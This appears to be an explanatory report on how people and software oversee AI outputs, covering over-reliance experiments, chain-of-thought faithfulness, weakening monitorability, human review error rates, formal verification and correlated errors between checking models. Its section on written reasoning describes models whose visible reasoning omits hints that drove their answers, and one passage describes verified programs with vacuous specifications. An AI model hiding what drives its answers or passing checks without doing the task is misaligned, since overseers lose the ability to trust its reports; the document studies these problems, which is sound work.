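Clinicians scored significantly lower when they saw wrong advice with a list of features than when they saw no advice. The list was short and easy to read, but it did not protect them from the error. It may have made the wrong advice more persuasive, but the difference between the scores with the list (0.262) and with no explanation (0.298) could be due to chance. Clinicians were about as confident in their choices after seeing bad advice as they were with no advice.

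Correct advice didn't help much either. Accepting every recommendation would have earned a score of 0.667, but the clinicians averaged only 0.356 with advice, almost the same as without it. Jacobs and colleagues had told them that each recommendation came from a different model, to keep them from forming a general view of the system's accuracy. The clinicians therefore had explanations but no track record to judge by, whereas in a real clinic they might have learned when to trust the system. They were also answering an online survey for a $20 gift card rather than treating real patients.

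*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations sometimes make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers in harder mazes but made little difference in easy ones. They helped more when they were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for a correct one.

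Whether the explanation helped depended on how much work it saved. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is quick. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photograph of a meal gains little from an AI's list of calories for each ingredient, because checking the list is about as hard as guessing the total. In such cases, people may reasonably decide not to check the explanation.

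Mazes have clear right answers and little is at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. But the condition explains why the list of features helped the clinicians so little. Knowing which parts of a patient's history influenced a model does not tell a psychiatrist whether the drug will work. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient whose high blood pressure had caused heart disease. If it had come with the reason that the patient had no heart problems, the clinician could easily have compared that with the notes and would have found the mistake.

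At the port, a useful explanation would mark the area of the X-ray that led the software to flag the container. If that cut the time needed to open and search a container by 45%, the inspectors could search all 543 flagged containers in a day instead of 300. They would still have to be careful, because goods might also lie outside the marked area. If searches missed too much, a clean result would no longer justify releasing a container.

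### Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. These steps may leave out what actually led to the answer, even though they appear to offer the reasons the critics want.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains how this can happen. In faithful reasoning, information passes from the question into the written steps, and from those steps into the answer. But the model can also draw on the question directly when it answers, so something in the question may influence the answer without passing through the steps. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot to "confirm" that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon. That word might make the model more likely to say yes, even though its written reasoning discusses only the manifest.

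Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out part of why it chose an answer by putting a misleading hint in the question. If the model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning is probably incomplete. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

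The account a user sees may also differ from the model's longer working notes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 questions with misleading hints, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. The working notes and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases. The figure ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. Some models might have chosen the same wrong answers without the hint, so the cause of any single answer is uncertain.

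Researchers also test written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and then seeing whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer with half its reasoning removed, it probably did not need that half. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models may go on writing steps long after they have settled on an answer. To a reader, those later steps would still look like part of how the model reached its answer.

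Written reasoning still has some value. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than other models, but also notes that models can leave out key factors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper has to use what she writes down, but she can add two and two in her head and write any explanation she likes. Written steps could therefore be quite good evidence of how a model reached its answer on the hardest problems.

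But models need less written reasoning as they improve. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A model may no longer need to show its working on a problem that once required it, and evidence about the faithfulness of an older model's reasoning may not apply to its successor.

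If software that scores containers stopped showing its reasoning, it would matter little as long as the port could keep testing the scores. It matters more for systems that carry out long and varied tasks, because they may have no track record on the task at hand. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI should not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. To achieve that, developers might have to accept a slower or less capable model, the same kind of sacrifice Bainbridge asked of process plant designers.

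People can still use written reasoning as an argument, even if it is a poor record of how the model reached its answer. If a chatbot cites an intercept as evidence of what a ship is carrying, an analyst can read the intercept and see whether it supports the claim.

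## Does human review catch the errors?

Organisations that do not fully trust a system often have a person approve its outputs before anyone acts on them. This helps if the person spots the system's mistakes and leaves its correct answers alone. Researchers have measured how well people do both, mostly in experiments where the researchers knew the right answers and had planted some of the mistakes.

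### Advice against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people online to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants needed logic but no medical knowledge. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one that would still work 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A best answer scored 1, an inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0, so the AI alone would have averaged 0.70. Over-reliance was the share of the AI's inferior or wrong recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.

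In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with countdown timers on the screen or without them:

| Advice | Timers | Over-reliance | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | – | 86 | 0.66 |
| None | Yes | – | 44 | 0.51 |
| Shown with the puzzle | No | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| Shown with the puzzle | Yes | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
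| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |

Among people who saw the advice before answering, those with timers followed bad advice much more often than those without, and took little more than half as long. They still scored almost as well, whereas people who got no advice scored far lower with timers than without. Because the AI was usually right, relying on it was a reasonable way to cope with a deadline. People with timers who answered before seeing the advice accepted less bad advice but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and their scores were not significantly different from those of people with timers who saw the advice first.

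The other experiment, with 159 people, found a weaker effect. Each person alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks, and over-reliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56% with the timer, which could be chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept working fast in untimed blocks after they had done a timed one, which would hide the effect of time pressure. That explanation is plausible, but only one of the two experiments showed that time pressure makes people over-rely. If it is right, reviewers who rush in the morning could also be less careful in the afternoon, even when they have more time.

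Time pressure can also make people worse at using good advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an answer, saw an AI's opinion that was deliberately wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. In some rounds they earned a bonus only for a correct answer within 30 seconds. When the AI's opinion came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, the time limit made people less likely to adopt correct advice and less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. They used only about 20 of their 30 seconds on each review, so they seem to have rushed more than they needed to.

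### Doctors who see wrong advice

Professionals with training in AI also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

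Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The second group's average includes three cases where the advice was sound. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the loss in the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from errors misleading physicians and how much came from their not getting the correct advice the other group received. The physicians might have scored well below 84.9% with no advice at all, so automation bias may not explain the whole gap.

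Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists had to give each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks, and they believed that a new AI product was suggesting the category. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

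| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But like the physician trial, this study compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice.

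*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the more useful comparison, because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's mark. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it was 63% both times. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers may be partly luck. It may also be easier to recognise a harmless bend in a vessel, once it has been pointed out, than to decide which category a mammogram belongs in.

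### When it pays to accept bad advice

Psychologists often treat over-reliance as a lapse of attention or too much trust. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that it can also be a sensible response to how an organisation rewards people. Suppose a reviewer can either accept the AI's answer, which is right with probability P(AI), or work out her own, which is right with probability P(own). On average, accepting is worth

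P(AI) × reward − (1 − P(AI)) × penalty,

and working out her own answer is worth

P(own) × reward − (1 − P(own)) × penalty − effort.

Comparing the two, she does at least as well by accepting whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(own) − effort / (reward + penalty).

Because working through a case takes effort, a reviewer has reason to accept answers that are somewhat less likely to be right than her own. Suppose she gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.2 for working through a case herself. Avoiding that work then makes up for a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points. If she would be right 90% of the time on her own, she should accept the advice of any system that is right at least 80% of the time. With a system that is right 85% of the time, she saves herself the effort, but her employer gets 15 errors in every hundred cases instead of 10.

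The gap shrinks as the reviewer's own stakes rise. If a welfare officer suffers nothing when a family receives a false debt notice, and falls behind if she spends an hour checking it, she has little reason to investigate, however well she knows the system's error rate. Many officers would investigate anyway because they care about the family. The model leaves that out, so it predicts behaviour best where the work is anonymous and pay depends on output.

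Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's label or go to another screen and choose a label themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus another 3 if they had worked it out themselves. A third earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus another 6 if they had worked it out themselves and the AI had low confidence on that image.

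The first group accepted the AI's label for 51% of images, the second for 13% and the third for 20%. Accuracy differed much less, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. The targeted bonus helped mainly on images that people tend to classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. With the flat bonus, people often chose to work independently and then entered the AI's label anyway (45%, compared with 17% in the first group). Some of those matches were surely honest agreement, but participants also admitted choosing to work independently for the money. An employer who looked only at how often people made that choice would have overestimated the flat bonus's benefit.

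### Is the pair better than either alone?

People also overrule AI when it is right. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring, a Purdue University researcher who has studied fact-checkers. The fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overruled the AI even when it was 95% sure, and when it was very confident, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. Moehring attributes this mostly to their overconfidence in their own knowledge.

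More than 225 radiologists used an AI that was better at reading chest X-rays than about three-quarters of them. On average, it made them no more accurate. They did better with the AI when its predictions were confident, especially when they confidently ruled out a problem, but worse than with no AI when its predictions were uncertain. This was partly because they gave the predictions too little weight, and partly because they treated them as separate evidence although they came from the same X-ray. A faint shadow that slightly raised both the radiologist's suspicion and the AI's estimate could therefore be counted twice.

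*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to see whether such results are typical. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, to compare experiments that used different scales. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

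The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single experiment with the same design show the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
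| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That would be a problem for many workplaces. Bainbridge pointed out that organisations usually bring in a system because it does the job better than their staff. When it does, a human check tends to lower accuracy.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI and found similar results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The second figure also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments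 test the AI by itself.

Neither review shows that organisations should remove the person. An experiment can show whether the person or the AI performed better, but an employer may not know this in advance, or the answer may vary from case to case. The reviews also average many kinds of performance, so they give little evidence of whether people caught the few errors that would have done the most harm.

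*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful reading of the 2024 data. The researchers reviewed the 74 papers behind the data and found that the typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on outcomes.

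Feedback seemed to matter most when people also received explanations of the AI's output. People who received explanations but no feedback did worse with the AI than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). Those who received both did better (g = 0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 results. Its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be nil or slightly harmful. The interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 0 to 0.94.

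None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks, and Berger and colleagues say that only new experiments can establish the cause. Their account makes sense, because a person who never learns the outcome can't learn which explanations to believe. If it is right, review should work better in weather forecasting than at the port, where nobody finds out what was in the containers inspectors didn't open.

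### The error that review leaves behind

Simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer makes a system more accurate. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. Out of all outputs, she removes errors amounting to e × c. The system was right in the other 1 − e, and she adds errors there amounting to (1 − e) × w. If she reviews every case, the error rate afterwards is

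e − ec + (1 − e)w.

Suppose she catches half of the errors and wrongly overrules one correct output in a hundred. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, her review cuts the error rate to 3.45%. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the same review raises the rate to 1.49%, because she now finds few errors to correct and many correct outputs to spoil. Review breaks even when ec = (1 − e)w, which gives

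e = w / (c + w),

or about 2% for this reviewer. The last column of the table adds a less observant colleague who catches only a fifth of the errors.

| System's error rate | After review, c = 50%, w = 1% | After review, c = 20%, w = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.90% | 8.90% |
| 5% | 3.45% | 4.95% |
| 2% | 1.98% | 2.58% |
| 1% | 1.49% | 1.79% |
| 0.1% | 1.05% | 1.08% |

The reviewer makes 1% of correct outputs wrong, so the final error rate never falls much below 1%, however good the system becomes. If a hospital or bank upgrades its software but keeps the same review procedure, the review can therefore start to add more errors than it removes without anyone noticing.

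The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks in the earlier table. People identifying birds brought the error rate down to 10%, so by the formula they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, the error rate rose to 31%, so people must have overruled at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they caught any of its errors.

When some errors do more harm than others, human review can reduce the number of errors and still increase the total harm. Suppose the port refuses all 543 flagged containers unopened, which results in 993 units of harm a day. An officer then reads the paperwork for each one and can release it. She correctly releases half of the 498 harmless containers, but she also releases one in ten of the 45 dangerous ones because their papers look sound. The number of mistakes falls from 503 to about 259 a day, but the harm rises to 1,190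 units, because the 4.5 extra dangerous containers she lets through do more harm than the 249 wrongful refusals she prevents. Given how the port weighs the two kinds of error, her review is worthwhile only if she releases fewer than about 6% of the dangerous containers. An organisation therefore needs to measure how many errors of each kind its reviewers correct and how many they introduce.

### Losing the skill to check

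Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors over time. Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer practised, and there is some evidence of this among doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

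That is a large drop in a short time, but the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. The study measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, a skill related to but different from catching the AI's mistakes.

Evidence from other fields that AI use causes lasting skill loss is mostly indirect. Holstein and colleagues cite a finding that people who worked with AI from the start showed less brain activity than people who first worked alone, but lower activity during a task does not prove that anyone has lost a skill. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their pooled experiments do not show whether people keep their skills. The evidence for lasting loss is therefore much weaker than the evidence for over-reliance.

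Even a moderate loss would matter, though. If the reviewer who caught half of a system's errors began to catch only 30%, and the system was wrong 5% of the time, the error rate after her review would be 4.45% instead of 3.45%. The break-even point would rise from about 2% to 3.2%. Her employer probably wouldn't notice either change unless someone kept testing both her and the software.

### Review in bulk

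Australia's Robodebt scheme did not use AI, but it shows what can happen when staff have to approve large numbers of automated outputs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced it from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019. The scheme averaged people's annual income from tax records across the year's fortnights, then issued debt notices to people whose average was higher than the income they had declared while on benefits. The government unlawfully recovered more than A$750 million from more than 380,000 people (The New Daily, 2023).

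The averages often misstated what people earned in a given fortnight. A man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and correctly declare no income while he claims benefits. His annual income of A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight, so he would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight he was out of work.

Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, partly because internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* quotes the department's denial that staff on income reviews had weekly targets. But Karen Harfield, a former general manager, told the royal commission that senior staff had resisted an overhaul because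 government budget targets required more interventions, The New Daily (2022) reported.

Relaxing the targets would probably not have been enough. Luke Baker, a review officer at the welfare agency Centrelink from 2014 to 2017, testified that the debts came with "no rationale" and that staff had no training in how to review decisions based on averages, according to InDaily (2023). An officer who checked the imaginary man's notice against his tax record would have found that the income was real and the division correct. She would have needed his payslips to find the mistake, so more officers checking the same file would also have approved the false debt.

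Reviewers may also share the aims that produced the error. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, some had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and some had no advice. The researchers told those with the biased AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

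The professionals followed the two systems equally often, and those with the biased one discriminated against women and Italians. Even when an AI's recommendation strongly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as an aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The professionals often overruled the AI, but partly to suit their own preferences, so their interventions did not remove its bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and to learn how their decisions turned out.

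Participants in this experiment made only 12 choices each. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers in a real job as their workload grew. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting them. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. In April 2026, output per developer reached about twice its earlier level. The total number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many to handle.

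The share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that they commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while they still silently approved about half of all changes. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, but the number they silently approved doubled. Apparently, reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the extra changes without it. Automated reviewers filled part of the gap, going from covering about 19% of changes to 84%.

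The code did not visibly get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly across the company. In the two weeks after adding AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the software.

This may be because human reviewers never caught many of the faults that lead to a reversal, because automated reviewers caught them instead, or because the faults are still in the code. He and colleagues warn that both measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Engineers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem with it, so the number of reversals could stay low simply because fewer people read the code. The company could check for remaining faults by having engineers thoroughly examine a random sample of the changes that nobody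 had commented on, much as the port opens some of the containers that its software did not flag.

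## Can software check the software?

When people cannot read everything, an organisation can leave some of the checking to software, as the company with too many code changes did. This works best where an answer takes much less work to check than to produce. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, scheduling exams for thousands of students without clashes is hard, but a simple program can find any clashes in a finished timetable.

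Other claims are harder to test, such as that a program will never crash. Running it a million times shows only that it did not crash on those inputs. A formal proof can cover every input, and a machine can check each of its small steps.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Proof assistants such as Lean use a small core program, called the kernel, to check each step of a proof against fixed rules. If an AI writes a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it, and some computing time is wasted. Unless the kernel itself has a fault, people need to understand only the statement being proved, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and not the proof.

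A proof can be much longer than the statement it proves. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude wrote a Lean version of the proof in 11 days. That version has 13 million lines, though the theorem's statement still fits on one line.

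Engineers call the same approach formal verification when they apply it to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that it used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed software huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned the tests into precise statements about all inputs up to a certain size, and Claude wrote the proofs.

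The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the results. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed.

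### What a proof leaves open

Each of these proofs shows that a test program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs assume that the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and an operating system that behaves like the team's model of Linux. The guarantee does not cover someone who uses the same library on another kind of processor or from several threads, or who still runs the unrepaired version of a library that Claude had to fix before it could prove anything.

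The team also had to choose what to prove. A payment library could send money to the wrong account without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs. They break the implicit rules for how the software should work, but automated tools rarely detect them. Claude could prove more about the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, because a published standard defines what that code should do.

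Someone therefore has to get the statement right, and for a complex system it can be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, and a mistake in them could make a valid proof irrelevant.

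A specification can also require almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no statement of what their result should be, so the verifier checked only properties such as whether they would finish running. Only 1.9% tied the result to a definition in the specification. A few of the others may have had a useful condition written directly into the program.

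In the paper's example of a condition that is too weak, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a link between the result and the specification, but on two sets of tasks, 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed tests that the system had not been given.

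Some requirements are hard to state. Engineers must state a property before they can verify it, and TLA+, a language for describing how systems should behave, cannot express some of the properties they care about. Wayne (2026), who teaches and promotes TLA+, describes these limits in *What TLA+ can and can't check*.

### Judgements without a checker

No kernel can check whether a government intends to attack, because there are no fixed rules for inferring intentions from troop movements. A forecast can be tested exactly, but usually only after the decision has been made. A biopsy may settle a diagnosis, but doctors may have to treat the patient before they have the result, and for conditions such as sepsis they also disagree about the definition.

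Software can still check parts of such a judgement, such as whether a cited intercept exists and contains the quoted words, whether the dates agree, or whether a drug dose is within the normal range. In the Chinese ship case, a program like this could have caught an invented quotation, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a real one. To catch such wrong conclusions, organisations increasingly use a second language model to review the first one's work.

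### Two models, one mistake

Suppose two models look for errors in the same reports, and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But some errors are harder to notice than others, and the models may have learned the same misconceptions. These are correlated errors, mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases. If each model misses a share p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then the share that both miss is

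p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the result is 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5.5%. The second model then catches only 45% of the errors the first one missed. It would catch 90% if ρ were 0 and none if ρ were 1.

A second checker also adds false alarms. Suppose the port buys a second program with the same error rates as the first and refuses every container that either program flags. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two programs' misses and between their false alarms.

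| | One program | Two, independent | Two, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous containers released | 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Harmless containers refused | 498 | 970 | 734 |
| Daily cost | 993 | 1,020 | 1,006 |

Even with independent errors, the port would lose slightly more than before, because the extra false alarms outweigh the extra finds. If it refused only containers that both programs flag, it would lose a little less than with one program, 965 units if the errors are independent or 979 if they are correlated. The second program would be more useful for choosing which containers to open. A container that only one program flags has a 0.94% chance of being dangerous, which is close to the action threshold, where checking is most valuable.

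Language models told to look for mistakes can raise many false alarms. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), instructions designed to catch errors led small models to reject up to 37% of correct proofs.

### How alike are the errors?

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the errors of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier questions and 0.38 on a harder set. If two models were each wrong 10% of the time, at those correlations both would be wrong on 5.1% and 4.4% of questions, respectively.

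Adding more models helps less than the correlation between pairs suggests. All 15 were wrong on 16 of the 480 easier questions, so voting could not have produced the right answers. Chen also tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

Models often give the same wrong answer, which makes the mistake look like a consensus. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

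Models may share errors even more when they make judgements about the future. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Asking the same model again is a particularly weak check. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and on most data sets the correlation between errors was about 0.9 for two attempts by the same model and 0.6 for two different models. Both papers measured the size and direction of numerical errors, so their figures can't be used in the formula above, which deals with whether answers are right or wrong.

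*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on much of the same public text, so using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. It recommends measuring the correlation between the models' errors, and measuring it again whenever a model changes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

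Lower correlation between models also does not guarantee fewer shared mistakes, because a more independent partner may be less accurate, which can cancel out the benefit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, reading their judgements from both their answers and their internal activity. With one method of reading internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

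Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require the right answers. An analyst asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

Giving the checking model different evidence may help more than using a different model. In the ship case, a second model that read only the first model's summary could not have discovered that the first had misread an intercept. A second model with the original intercepts might have caught the error, although it could have misread them in the same way.

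### What people do with a second opinion

Even an imperfect second model could help by showing people where to look harder. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, along with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that they could choose to consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

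Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which was meant to set their expectations. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average rating from three models of different families. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

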